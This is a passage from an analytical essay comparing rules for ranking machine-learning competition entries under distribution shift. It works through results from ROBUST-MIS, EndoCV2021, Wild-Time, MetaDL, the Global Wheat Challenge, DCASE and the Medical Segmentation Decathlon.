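Switching to the surface measure changed the accuracy rankings more than the robustness rankings. In the binary task, haoyun tied with fisensee for first place on accuracy, and the robustness order did not change. In the multi-instance task, Uniandes replaced fisensee as the most accurate, while www remained first on robustness.

### Did every team's scores fall?

Roß and colleagues conclude that performance degrades as the test data differ more from the training data. Across the three stages, the median team's mean Dice score was 0.88, 0.87 and 0.85 for binary segmentation, and 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 for multi-instance segmentation. However, the lowest team mean in the binary task rose from 0.73 to 0.76, then fell to 0.69, so at least one system must have done better on new patients than on the training patients. Only the individual teams' scores can show whether ranking by worst stage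 would have differed from ranking by last stage.

The appendix shows the teams' segmentation ranks at each stage only as plots. The published version also has a table of every team's Dice scores, which is enough for the calculation. These are the figures for binary segmentation:

| Team | Mean: stage 1 | Mean: stage 2 | Mean: stage 3 | 5th percentile: stage 1 | 5th percentile: stage 2 | 5th percentile: stage 3 |
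|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fisensee | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| haoyun | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.64 | **0.42** | 0.52 |
| CASIA_SRL | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 | **0.43** | 0.50 |
| Uniandes | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| caresyntax | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| SQUASH | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| www | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.68 | **0.37** | 0.52 |
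| Djh | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| VIE | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NCT | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Bold marks the 5th percentiles that are lower on stage 2 than on stage 3. (For www, the table of stage scores gives 0.52 on stage 3 and the official ranking gives 0.49. With 0.52, the team would have tied haoyun for first place on robustness.)

NCT, which had the lowest mean on all three stages, was the only team whose mean rose from one stage to the next in either segmentation task. It still did worst on stage 3, so the organisers' conclusion holds for the means, though most of the falls are small. Scores on typical frames barely changed, with fisensee's median at 0.96 on the first two stages and 0.95 on the third. Most of the loss came from the bad frames. The 5th percentile dropped from 0.76 to 0.34 for fisensee and from 0.69 to zero for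 caresyntax.

### What the worst-stage rule would have given

If each stage is scored by its mean, ranking teams by their worst stage gives the same order as ranking them by the last stage, because every team's lowest mean is on stage 3 or tied there after rounding. Under either rule, haoyun would have won the binary task with 0.89 and Uniandes the multi-instance task with 0.80. Averaging the three stages would have put fisensee first in the binary task, since it led on stages 1 and 2 and trailed by only 0.01 on stage 3.

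With 5th percentiles, the two rules disagree about first place in the binary task. CASIA_SRL, haoyun and www, the three most robust teams in the official ranking, all had their lowest values on stage 2, at 0.43, 0.42 and 0.37. Ranking by worst stage would therefore have put CASIA_SRL ahead of haoyun and given it the €1,000 prize. On stage 3, haoyun leads CASIA_SRL by 0.02, but its score there is 0.10 above its minimum, while CASIA_SRL's is 0.07 above.

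The other teams keep their places. In the multi-instance task, CASIA_SRL and www also did slightly worse on stage 2 (0.18 and 0.30, respectively) than on stage 3, but the order of the seven teams does not change.

Ranking by the minimum would have based the prize on stage 2, the smallest test set. It has about 450 frames with instruments, so its 5th percentile depends on the worst 22 or so, which come from only four operations. CASIA_SRL's margin of 0.01 on so few frames is poor evidence that it is more robust. The organisers instead used only stage 3, their largest test set, where about 110 frames fall below the 5th percentile.

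As with systems A, B and C, the averages do not show the change. The ten teams' average 5th percentile fell from about 0.5 on stage 1 to 0.3 on stage 2 and a little over 0.2 on stage 3, yet the three teams competing for first place improved between stages 2 and 3.

The same calculation is impossible for the surface measure, because the organisers published its stage results only as plots of ranks. For detection they gave F1 scores, and no team's score rises from one stage to the next, so each team's lowest score is its last. The worst-stage order therefore matches the official one, except that SQUASH and fisensee, fourth and fifth, tie at 0.86 after rounding.

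An earlier version of the detection ranking shows another risk of taking minimums, which is that a mistake on any one stage can decide the outcome. At the conference the organisers ranked the teams by mean average precision, another common measure for detection. They later switched to F1 because they found an error in their implementation and because mean average precision needed confidence scores that the entries did not supply. Team VIE dropped from second place to last, while Uniandes stayed first. In the faulty results Uniandes scored 1.000 on stages 1 and 3 but 0.833 on stage 2, so the worst-stage rule would have put SQUASH first, with a lowest value of 0.966. (The captions of the two appendix tables with these results seem to be swapped, since the F1 values match the corrected ranking.) Organisers who rank by the minimum therefore need to check every stage as carefully as the last.

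### What a human achieved on stage 2

To find out what score is realistically possible, the organisers asked a medical student with six years of labelling experience to annotate all of stage 2 and ranked him as an extra team. In the binary task, his mean was 0.91, against 0.90 for fisensee, the best system. His 5th percentile was 0.73, against 0.54 for fisensee. The system did much worse than the student on its bad frames, so comparing only the means would wrongly suggest that it had reached human level.

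In the multi-instance task, the student had a mean of 0.88 and a 5th percentile of 0.47, compared with 0.84 and 0.39 for Uniandes. The organisers were surprised at how low his 5th percentile was and traced it mainly to instruments he had missed or marked wrongly, since his outlines were nearly always good when he found the instrument. So a 5th percentile of 0.47 is far below the maximum of 1 but close to what a trained person managed on these frames.

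The student's scores could serve as a fixed reference for measuring each system's shortfall on stage 2. He did not annotate the other two stages, so nobody can rank the systems by their largest shortfall or tell how much of the drop on stage 3 comes from frames that are harder for everyone. Some of the drop may well come from frames with more instruments. The winner of the multi-instance accuracy ranking averaged 0.82 on frames with one instrument, 0.62 with three and 0.45 with more than three. Stage 2 frames show at most three instruments, so if stage 3 frames show more, its scores would be lower even if the type of surgery made no difference.

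### How far stage 3 was from the training data

The Endoscopic Vision Challenge motivated the competition with the claim that algorithms trained for one operation in one hospital typically don't generalise. The stages tested whether algorithms generalise to a different operation, but not to a different hospital. All 30 videos came from the same department and were recorded with the same model of camera and the same light source, so even the stage 3 scores give no evidence about performance in a hospital with different equipment.

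The change of operation was modest too. Roß and colleagues note that all three operations are colorectal and that a rectal resection includes parts of a sigmoid resection. They expect that performance could fall more sharply on less similar surgery, such as surgery on the upper digestive tract. They call the drop of 0.03 in the median team's mean satisfying generalisation, but it was measured across similar operations.

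The organisers also checked rank stability by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 new test sets at random from the existing frames, with repeats, and recomputed the rankings for each. The robustness rankings varied more than the accuracy rankings. The organisers had expected this from rankings based on a 5th percentile, and they name it as one possible explanation. The bootstrap probably understates the uncertainty, because it resamples single frames, many of them nearly identical to their neighbours, from the same ten patients. It therefore can't show how the rankings would change with different patients.

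## Which other competitions rank by a worst result?

ROBUST-MIS 2019 measured the worst case over the frames of a single stage. Other competitions have used the lowest score from several runs of the same software, or an average that gives more weight to low scores. A non-exhaustive search of the literature up to October 2026 found no competition that ranks entries by their lowest score across stages of increasing distribution shift. The closest match is a benchmark for comparing training methods, which has no entrants or prizes.

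### The lowest score over later years

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) collects five datasets in which conditions change gradually over the years. A model trains on data up to a certain date and is then tested on data from each later period. One task is to tell whether a student in an American high-school yearbook portrait is male or female. The model trains on portraits from before 1970 and is tested on later ones, taken after fashions had changed.

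For each training method, Yao and colleagues report the average score over the later periods and the lowest score in any one period, which they use to measure robustness over time. If each period is treated as a stage, the lowest score is the worst-stage score $W(i)$, except that no stage comes from the training years. Neither figure is an official ranking, but the published results are enough to compare the two. The table covers 13 methods on the two image tasks and 11 on the others. Scores are accuracies in percent, except on the task of predicting deaths in hospital, where guessing scores 50 and perfectly separating deaths from survivals scores 100.

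| Task | Lowest score of the method with the best average | Best lowest score of any method | Place of the best-average method by lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 67.90 | 69.62 | 3 |
| Land use in satellite images | 46.00 | 46.01 | 2 |
| Readmission to hospital | 64.69 | 64.69 | 1 |
| Deaths in hospital | 64.81 | 71.40 | 6 |
| Topics of news headlines | 68.89 | 69.52 | 5 |
| Subjects of research papers | 48.18 | 48.19 | 2 |

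The two rules produce different winners on five of the six tasks, though the margin is only 0.01 on two of those five. On the yearbook task, the top three methods reverse order. Their averages are 84.25, 83.65 and 81.98, and their lowest scores are 67.90, 68.53 and 69.62.

The largest change is in predicting deaths. This task has only two test periods, so the better score can be calculated from the average and the minimum. The method with the best average scored about 91 in one period and 65 in the other, while the method with the best minimum scored about 82 and 71. A hospital that expects its patients to keep changing might well prefer the second method. However, the average for ordinary training on this task had a standard deviation of about 9 points over three random seeds, so the second method's 6.6-point lead in the minimum may be luck.

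The method with the best minimum there was a version of GroupDRO, which trains a model to do well on whichever group it currently handles worst. Yao and colleagues used windows of time as the groups. On the other five tasks, GroupDRO's lowest score was below that of ordinary training, by as much as 9 points on the satellite images. Training a model to handle the worst of the past years therefore did not reliably protect it in later ones. Yao and colleagues found no method that was consistently more robust than ordinary training. They note that methods of this family had also given disappointing results in WILDS, an earlier benchmark of ten real-world datasets with shifts between domains and subpopulations.

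On the satellite and hospital tasks, scores generally fell over time, so the minimum is usually the score on the last period. The yearbook models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than from 1981 to 1986, so their minimum can come from an earlier period.

Yao and colleagues also define a second protocol, for models that their owners update regularly. A new model is trained at each point in time and given its lowest score over a fixed number of following periods. The final score is the average of these minimums. This is less strict than taking a single minimum over all the results, because one very bad period affects only the few models tested on it soon after training.

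### The lowest of three runs

In the MetaDL challenge at the NeurIPS 2021 conference, entries had to learn to distinguish five new classes of image using five examples of each. Training usually involves random numbers, so the same software can score differently each time it runs. The organisers therefore ran every final entry three times with different random seeds and kept only the lowest accuracy on each dataset. El Baz, Ullah and colleagues (2022) write in *Lessons learned from the NeurIPS 2021 MetaDL challenge* that this was meant to make results more reproducible and to prevent anyone from winning by chance.

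Ranking teams by their lowest run penalises software whose scores vary between runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean. El Baz and colleagues published only the lowest runs, so it isn't clear whether the penalty changed any team's rank.

The organisers then ranked the 15 teams on each of five datasets and averaged the ranks. Ranking teams by their worst result would have changed the outcome, because the winning team, ForeverYong, came first on three datasets and second on another but had no result on the fifth. Its code used a fixed number of classes that didn't suit the final data. The table gives the top six teams, with the missing result counted as 0.

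| Team | Official average rank | Lowest accuracy over the five datasets | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForeverYong | 3.80 | 0 | 0.767 |
| henrygouk | 4.00 | 0.419 | 0.769 |
| padawan | 4.00 | 0.488 | 0.781 |
| pikachu | 4.20 | 0.355 | 0.746 |
| ekremtzr | 4.60 | **0.732** | **0.834** |
| sheling343 | 5.20 | 0.515 | 0.742 |

Ranking by the lowest dataset would have put ForeverYong last of all 15 teams and moved ekremtzr from fifth place to first. Ranking by mean accuracy would also have put ekremtzr first, so only the average of ranks favored a different team. On the first dataset, eight teams scored between 0.937 and 0.985, and ekremtzr was the lowest of them. On the third dataset, ekremtzr scored 0.921 while henrygouk scored 0.419. Henrygouk's lead of 0.04 over ekremtzr on the first dataset put it four places ahead, while its deficit of 0.50 on the third put it only seven places behind.

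ForeverYong's win was also narrower than it looks. The results rank its failed entry 14th on the fifth dataset, tied with the worst entry that ran. If the organisers had ranked it behind that entry, at 15th, its average would have been 4.00, and three teams would have tied for first. The rules break ties in favour of the team that submitted first.

Whether ForeverYong deserved to win depends on what the ranking is for. With the bug fixed, the software scored 0.939 on the fifth dataset, better than any rival, and its lowest accuracy over all five was 0.921. That matters to someone choosing a method to build on, but someone who has to run the software as delivered would get nothing on one of the five datasets. El Baz and colleagues chose the average rank to reward generalists, and they report that two other ways of combining the datasets gave the same top four. Ranking by the minimum over datasets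 is a stricter test of generality, but it doesn't distinguish a programming error from a real inability.

For the next edition, the organisers changed the order of the steps. *NeurIPS'22 Cross-Domain MetaDL competition* (Carrión-Ojeda, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes running each final entry three times, as before, but averaging each run's score over 6,000 test tasks from ten datasets before taking the lowest of the three averages. Suppose a system scores 0.9 and 0.5 on two datasets in one run, 0.5 and 0.9 in another, and 0.7 on both in the third. The 2021 rule gives it 0.5 on each dataset, while the 2022 rule gives it 0.7 overall. The new rule penalises a system for a run that is bad overall, but not for instability that cancels out between datasets.

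The 2022 tasks have between 2 and 20 classes, so Carrión-Ojeda and colleagues also adjust accuracy for chance. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1.

*Meta-learning from Learning Curves Challenge* (Nguyen, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a third competition, in which entries had to choose which learning algorithm to train on a new dataset and for how long. The organisers ran each entry three times with the same seed and counted the worst run, to penalise teams that broke the rules by not fixing the random numbers in their own code. If a team had fixed them, all three runs should agree, so using the worst one makes no difference. The organisers then averaged the scores over 30 datasets.

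Isabelle Guyon is an author of all three papers, so the lowest-run rule seems more likely to be the habit of one circle of organisers than a practice several groups adopted independently. The rule is easy to adopt because it needs no new test data, but three runs on the same data don't measure how well a system would work at a different hospital or in a later year.

### When one domain supplies most of the test cases

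Organisers who want software that works everywhere usually test it on data from several sources, or domains, such as hospitals or farms. If they average over all cases, the domain with the most cases has the most influence on the score.

This happened in a contest on the data science platform Kaggle. *Global Wheat Challenge 2020* (David, Ogidi and colleagues, 2021) analyses the contest, in which up to 2,245 competitors wrote software to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. The training images came from Europe and North America, and the test images from Asia and Australia. About three quarters of the test images came from one Japanese collection, and only 20 came from a Chinese one.

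David and colleagues recalculated the scores with equal weight for each domain. The second-place entry rose to first, the ninth-place entry rose to second, and the winner fell to third. The third-place entry dropped below 100th. All three prize-winning entries had official scores between 0.684 and 0.690, so small changes could easily reorder them, but a fall of about a hundred places suggests that the third-place entry did poorly outside the largest domain. The new weights may not explain all of the movement, because David and colleagues also corrected labelling errors and had to rewrite the scoring program. They warn that small differences of this sort can change the ranking severely.

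The choice of score also affected which techniques looked useful. Adding a method that pastes a patch of one training image into another lowered accuracy from 0.704 to 0.686 under the original score but raised it from 0.498 to 0.501 under equal weights. The 0.003 gain is too small to recommend the method, but a team that saw only the original score would have dropped it as harmful.

As a remedy, David and colleagues ranked the 2021 edition by an average over domains rather than by the lowest domain score. That seems wise, because some places supplied so few test images. If four domains have equal weight, each of the 20 Chinese images already counts as much as 50 from the large Japanese collection. Under a worst-domain rule, those 20 images could decide the whole ranking.

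David and colleagues also took the entry that came first under equal weights and tested it on new collections from other places. Its average score was 0.05 higher than an older reference method's, but it did better on only 16 of the 27 collections. They suspect that competitors had fitted their software to the few domains in the test set, and they recommend using at least 10 to 15 domains with contrasting conditions. Ranking by the minimum would still have required more domains, because competitors can tune an entry to the lowest of four domain scores just as they can to the average.

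Rankings outside agriculture also depend on the weights. *Position* (2026) examines ten benchmarks for language, images, sound and other data, with more than 1,000 comparisons between pairs of leading models, and finds that the order of models frequently reverses when different domains get priority. The size of the lead is a poor predictor of which pairs will reverse. A model that wins narrowly on every domain stays ahead under any weighting of the domains, while a model with a large average lead can fall behind if that lead comes from only a few.

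### Averages that lean towards the low scores

Some organisers want to penalise a weak result without letting it alone decide the ranking. DCASE, an annual sound recognition challenge, has a task of this kind, in which software must detect faulty machines from their sound. For each type of machine, teams get 990 clips of normal operation in one condition (the source domain) and ten in another (the target domain), where the speed, load or background noise may differ. The software must recognise faults in both conditions using the same alarm threshold.

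Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2*. For each machine type, they calculate how often the software gives a faulty clip a higher alarm score than a normal one, separately for normal clips from the source and the target domain. A third figure measures performance when false alarms must be rare. The official score is the harmonic mean of all these figures, which is the number of figures divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A low figure has a large reciprocal, so it pulls the harmonic mean down more than it would an ordinary average. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) points out that teams therefore lose by improving on one domain at the expense of the other.

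The worst result pulls the harmonic mean down fairly weakly. For example, one of the organisers' two baseline systems scores 71% on fans in the source domain and 39% in the target domain. The average of these two scores is 55%, the harmonic mean is 50% and the minimum is 39%. The next table shows the same comparison for all 21 figures that Nishida and colleagues give for the seven development machines.

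| Baseline | Average | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple autoencoder | 57.6 | 56.3 | 38.8 |
| Selective Mahalanobis | 57.0 | 55.3 | 38.6 |

The harmonic mean is within two points of the average and about 17 points above the minimum. It penalizes a low score heavily only when that score is close to zero, which rarely happens with a measure where guessing gives 50%.

Ranking by the minimum would have been worse here. Both baselines have their lowest figure on fans in the target domain, where they do worse than guessing. Those two figures differ by 0.2 points, which is less than each baseline varies between training runs. The ranking would therefore have depended only on these two figures and left out the 20 that contain some information.

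Subtracting a penalty for uneven results is another way to soften the minimum. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes this for ranking AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools). The proposal includes tests with increasing distribution shift, from "moderate" (equipment that played no part in the ranking) to "strongest" (reworded tasks with renamed machines and irrelevant details). The score is the agent's mean result on the original tasks minus two terms, one for how much its rank varies between the tests and one for the spread of its results across individual tasks. The weights of the three terms are undecided, and nobody has yet tested whether the score predicts performance in use.

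Such a penalty can violate dominance by ranking an agent below one that it matches or beats on every task. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 on every task, and another scores 0.6 on half of the tasks and 0.9 on the rest. The second agent's mean is 0.75, but the middle half of its results spans 0.3. If the spread has the same weight as the mean, its score falls to 0.45, below the first agent's 0.6. The two agents would tie under the minimum, and the second would win under the harmonic mean. Organisers who want to discourage uneven results should probably avoid a formula that can lower a system's score for doing better on some tasks.

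### What medical challenges do instead

Other medical challenges that test for generalisation mostly combine their test sets with fixed weights or a plain average. An organiser of the ATLAS 2022 challenge on outlining brain lesions, replying to a forum question by 89douner (2022), *How is final ranking determined?*, said that the hidden test cases would weigh four times as much as the public ones, to discourage teams from fitting their software to the public test data. The organisers described the hidden cases as a generalisability dataset. If the weights apply to the average score on each set, a team that loses 0.05 on the hidden cases has to gain 0.20 on the public ones to make up for it. This gives teams a strong incentive to do well on the hidden cases, but they can still offset a loss there with a gain on the public ones. The worst-stage rule doesn't allow this once the hidden score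 is the lower of the two.

The less weight a result carries, the more easily an entry can make up for a poor one with good results elsewhere. *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition outside medicine in which software had to predict the flow of air around a wing profile. Results at flow conditions outside the training range made up 30% of the total score. An entry with full marks on everything else and none on these unfamiliar conditions would have scored 70%. The third and fourth-placed entries scored 71.2% and 50.6%, so an entry could have come fourth without any marks for generalisation.

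The SegRap2025 challenge, another medical segmentation contest, averages ranks, so a single bad cohort can hurt a team no more than last place in that cohort would. The organisers first average each team's scores over the patients in a cohort. According to HiLab's *Evaluate and Ranking*, they then rank the teams on each structure and measure, average these ranks within the cohort, and average the results over cohorts. A missing result counts as 0, but because the organisers average over patients, software that crashes on 6% of them loses only about 6% of its average score. Under the 5th percentile used in ROBUST-MIS, it would lose its whole score.

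A recent medical challenge shows how much ranking by the worst result could matter. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) covers an eye-scan contest that scored every team on patients from Brest, in France, and on an external group from Algeria. On the task of classifying changes in disease activity, every team did worse on the Algerian patients, and the order of the teams changed completely. Ranking the teams by their worst site would therefore have given the Algerian order.

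The best argument for averaging comes from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon of 2018. Teams had to submit a single method that could learn ten segmentation tasks, from brain tumours to the spleen, without manual adjustment. They knew seven of the tasks during development. The other three were mystery tasks, for which they could retrain the method but not change it. The organisers ranked the teams on each task much as ROBUST-MIS did for accuracy, and then averaged the ranks.

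*The Medical Segmentation Decathlon* (Antonelli, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) concludes that consistent performance over many tasks is a strong sign that a method will generalise. One method, nnU-Net, won both the phase with known tasks and the phase with mystery tasks. Over the following two years it entered 53 further segmentation tasks, sometimes with small modifications, and won 33. For the 19 teams that completed both phases, the rank correlation between the known and the mystery tasks is about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some teams were exceptions, such as Lupin, which fell from fourth to thirteenth.

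This is good evidence that results on some tasks predict results on others, but it doesn't favour the average over the minimum. nnU-Net's worst rank over the 13 structures in the known tasks was fourth, and no other team had a better worst rank, so it would have finished first or joint first under either rule. Antonelli and colleagues didn't test whether a team's weakest task or its average better predicts its later results. Their result also concerns methods that train again on each new task, whereas the stages of a benchmark like ROBUST-MIS test a finished system on data it wasn't trained on.

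The organisers had a practical reason not to take the lowest Dice score. The typical team scored 0.94 on the spleen and 0.16 on colon cancer, which were both mystery tasks. The colon score would have been nearly every team's minimum in that phase, so the other two tasks would hardly have affected the ranking.

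## What goes wrong when later stages are not harder?

Spleen and colon cancer were equally new to the teams in the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, yet the typical team did very well on spleen and very badly on colon cancer. The stages of a benchmark can also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to their distance from the training data. Organisers set the shift order, which ranks stages by that distance, when they design the test. The difficulty order, which ranks stages by how low systems score on them, is known only from the results and can vary between systems.

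If no system scores lower on an earlier stage than on the last one, the last-stage and worst-stage rules give the same ranking, as the earlier proof showed. Otherwise, the last-stage rule can pick a system that fails on stage 2. The worst-stage rule accounts for that failure, but it may compare one system's score on stage 2 with another's on stage 3. If stage 2 has unusually hard images or careless labels, the winner may simply be the system that handles those best. That result doesn't measure robustness to distribution shift, even if organisers report it that way.

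### Why an unfamiliar stage can be easy

A hospital that is new to a system may have better cameras, or patients whose disease is easier to see. The Endoscopy Computer Vision Challenge (EndoCV), for example, tests systems on polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *A multi-center analysis of deep learning methods for video polyp detection* (Ghatwary, Chavarrias Solano and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Italian centres supplied more large polyps than any other centre in the 2022 edition. Large polyps are much easier to find. In the 2021 edition, four teams' detection scores on images from an unfamiliar hospital were 0.62 to 0.72 for large polyps and 0.16 to 0.39 for small ones (Ali, Ghatwary and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing generalisability of deep learning-based polyp detection and segmentation methods*). A system could therefore do better at an unfamiliar hospital with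 large polyps than at a familiar one with small polyps.

Labels can also change which stages are hardest. If the annotator for stage 2 draws outlines loosely, even a perfect system loses points on that stage. Stage 2 may then become the weakest stage for most entries, and the worst-stage rule would favour systems that make the same mistakes as the annotator.

Using a single shift order for all systems also assumes that they were trained on the same data. In EndoCV2022, team WürzVision added two public datasets to its training data, one of them with 49,136 frames of 100 polyps, and team SDS-RBS added two others. The test videos may therefore have been closer to one team's training data than to the other's. The problem is worse for models first trained on huge collections of internet images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) examines CLIP, which was trained on captioned internet images,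 and finds that it does well on the standard tests of generalisation without further training, possibly because its training data already included similar images. A stage of sketches is a large shift for a model trained only on photographs, but perhaps not for CLIP.

Organisers could measure the distance instead of assuming it, but measured distance may not predict difficulty either. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) ran an outlier detector on two collections of radar images, SAMPLE and MSTAR. The detector flagged most of the SAMPLE images as outliers, yet the classifiers remained highly accurate on them. It flagged fewer of the MSTAR images from the same range of viewing angles, but the classifiers were less accurate on those. On MSTAR images from a steeper angle, the model with the most flagged images was also the most accurate.

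### Polyp images from a sixth hospital

EndoCV2021 tested two kinds of shift, a new hospital and a new imaging technique. Teams trained on 3,242 frames of ordinary white-light images from five hospitals in France, Italy, Norway and the United Kingdom. The organisers then ran the software on 777 frames from new patients, in four sets:

- **Base set:** 124 video frames from the training hospitals. The breakdown by hospital shows white-light test frames from only two of the five.
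- **New hospital, single images:** 86 images from a sixth hospital, in Alexandria.
- **New hospital, video:** 432 video frames from Alexandria.
- **New technique:** 135 single images from the training hospitals, made with narrow-band imaging, which uses blue and green light to bring out blood vessels.

The supplement by Ali and colleagues has the scores for each set. The table shows average precision for detection and the mean Dice score for segmentation. Average precision falls with missed polyps, false alarms and badly placed boxes. Bold marks each team's weakest set.

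| Task | Team | Base set | Alexandria, single images | Alexandria, video | Narrow-band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AIM_CityU | 0.529 | 0.573 | **0.346** | 0.351 |
| Detection | GECE_VISION | 0.372 | 0.532 | **0.314** | 0.318 |
| Detection | HoLLYS_ETRI | 0.528 | 0.578 | **0.384** | 0.474 |
| Detection | JIN_ZJU | 0.552 | 0.604 | **0.309** | 0.446 |
| Segmentation | aggcmab | 0.834 | 0.827 | 0.749 | **0.709** |
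| Segmentation | AIM_CityU | 0.587 | 0.746 | **0.516** | 0.741 |
| Segmentation | HoLLYS_ETRI | **0.623** | 0.737 | 0.700 | 0.658 |
| Segmentation | MLC_SimulaMet | 0.878 | 0.835 | 0.737 | **0.684** |
| Segmentation | sruniga | 0.714 | 0.807 | **0.532** | 0.744 |

Several teams scored higher on unseen data than on seen data. In detection, all four teams scored higher on the single images from Alexandria than on video from the hospitals they had trained on. In segmentation, three of the five teams did, and the same three also scored higher on the narrow-band images. HoLLYS_ETRI scored higher on all three unseen sets than on the base set.

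This doesn't mean that an unfamiliar hospital helps, because the base set consists of video frames, many blurred or obscured by bubbles and stool, while the single images are clearer. In a fair comparison, video against video, all four detection teams scored between 0.06 and 0.24 lower on the Alexandria set than on the base set. Within Alexandria, they scored between 0.19 and 0.30 lower on video than on single images, and for every team this drop was larger than the drop between hospitals. The type of frame mattered more than the hospital, although the sets are small and contain different patients.

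The last-stage rule requires choosing which test set comes last, and the right choice isn't obvious. In the segmentation task, aggcmab would win with 0.749 if the video from Alexandria came last, but sruniga would win with 0.744 if the narrow-band images did, despite scoring only 0.532 on the Alexandria video. An organiser who considered a new imaging technique a larger shift than a new hospital would therefore have picked a system that does badly at a new hospital.

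The worst-stage rule avoids that mistake. It ranks aggcmab first with 0.709 and MLC_SimulaMet second with 0.684, although MLC_SimulaMet has the slightly higher average. Both scores come from the narrow-band images, so comparing them is fair. HoLLYS_ETRI ranks third with 0.623, its score on the base set. It did better on every shifted set, so organisers who published this as a ranking of robustness to shift would be wrong about HoLLYS_ETRI.

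### The deviation score

The organisers of EndoCV2021 used neither rule. They ranked teams by accuracy, speed and a deviation score, then averaged the ranks. The deviation score compares a team's results on an unseen set with its results on the base set. For each measure $m$, let

$$d_m = \begin{cases} |S_m^{\text{seen}} - S_m^{\text{unseen}}| & \text{if } S_m^{\text{unseen}} \ge (1-t)\,S_m^{\text{seen}} \text{ or } S_m^{\text{unseen}} \le (1+t)\,S_m^{\text{seen}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

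The deviation score is the average of $d_m$ over the measures, and lower is better. Detection has four measures: average precision overall and for small, medium and large polyps. Segmentation has five, including the Dice score. The tolerance $t$ is 10% for detection and 5% for segmentation.

The organisers presumably wanted to ignore differences within the tolerance, but the tolerance has no effect in the printed formula because every score meets at least one of the two conditions. Changing "or" to "and" would make things worse, since only the small differences would then count. The published deviation scores also don't match the printed formula, so the evaluation code probably computed them differently. For AIM_CityU on the narrow-band images, the formula gives 0.127 from the published detection scores, while the results table lists 0.089.

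A more basic problem is that the deviation score uses absolute differences, so it penalises a team for doing better on unseen data. HoLLYS_ETRI had the highest average precision in the detection task and the largest deviation score, 0.144. About 86% of its total difference, summed over all measures and unseen sets, comes from measures on which its score rose. On medium-sized polyps, for example, its score rose from 0.024 on the base set to 0.498 on the single images from Alexandria.

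The score also rewards systems that perform poorly on every set, much as ranking by the drop from stage 1 does. RetinaNet, an older method that the organisers ran for comparison, had the smallest deviation, 0.052. It finished fourth, ahead of GECE_VISION, even though GECE_VISION had a higher average precision on all four sets. RetinaNet was also much faster, but it would have finished ahead of GECE_VISION even if only the ranks for accuracy and deviation had counted.

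The organisers added the video from Alexandria only in the third round, so teams could not adapt to it. The order of the teams changed on this unseen video, according to the challenge's website, EndoCV2021 (2021). For the 2022 edition, Ghatwary and colleagues left out the deviation score and ranked teams by accuracy, with a weight of three quarters, and speed.

### What made the surgical frames hard

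The effects of hospital and frame type can be separated in EndoCV2021 only because Alexandria supplied both single images and video. Roß, Bruno and colleagues (2023) offer a more general method in *Beyond rankings* and apply it to the multi-instance task of ROBUST-MIS. They made 51,542 annotations on 2,728 images, recording whether each instrument was blurred by motion, too bright, too dark, or covered by blood, smoke, tissue or another instrument. They also recorded properties of the background and the whole image, such as a dirty lens.

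They then fitted a mixed model, a form of regression for data that come in groups. In simplified form,

$$y = \alpha + \sum_c \beta_c x_c + u + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the score on an image and $x_c$ is 1 if the image has property $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient $\beta_c$ estimates how much the property changes the score, and $\alpha$ is the average score when none of the properties is present. The term $u$ is what all images of the same patient have in common, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. Ordinary regression leaves out $u$ and treats a hundred frames from one operation as a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Medical imaging researchers seldom use mixed models, even though their data often have this structure. Roß, Bruno and colleagues found them in only 1.7% of 5,390 papers from the field's largest conference.

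The main sources of failure were underexposure, motion, partly hidden instruments, and smoke or other objects in the background. The researchers used these findings to design a new segmentation model, which performed especially well on images where the earlier models tended to fail.

None of these problems is specific to one type of surgery. Smoke and poor light occur in rectal resections as well as in the sigmoid resections of stage 3. Suppose a system scores 0.90 on well-lit frames and 0.70 on dark ones, whatever the operation. If 10% of the frames are dark in stage 2 and 40% in stage 3, its mean falls from 0.88 to 0.82, and organisers could easily attribute the whole fall to the new operation.

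The analysis followed the ten patients of stage 3, so it can't tell how much of the drop between stages came from such differences. To find out, the organisers would have to annotate all three stages and add the stage to the model as another property. Its coefficient would estimate the difference that remains between frames with the same recorded properties. (Many analyses first transform a score that lies between 0 and 1, and the coefficients are then no longer in Dice points.)

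Whether to adjust for darkness depends on the purpose of the ranking. If a new hospital's images are dark because its lamps are weaker, the darkness is part of the shift, and a buyer there will have to work with dark images. If stage 3 happens to include a few badly lit operations, the darkness is an accident of sampling. The regression can't distinguish these cases, so organisers have to decide from what they know about the hospitals.

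### When better systems are better everywhere

In many benchmarks, the systems that do best on familiar data also do best on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between performance on the two kinds of data for a wide range of models, on images including everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife. The correlation was weaker for some artificially corrupted photographs and for tissue images from different hospitals.

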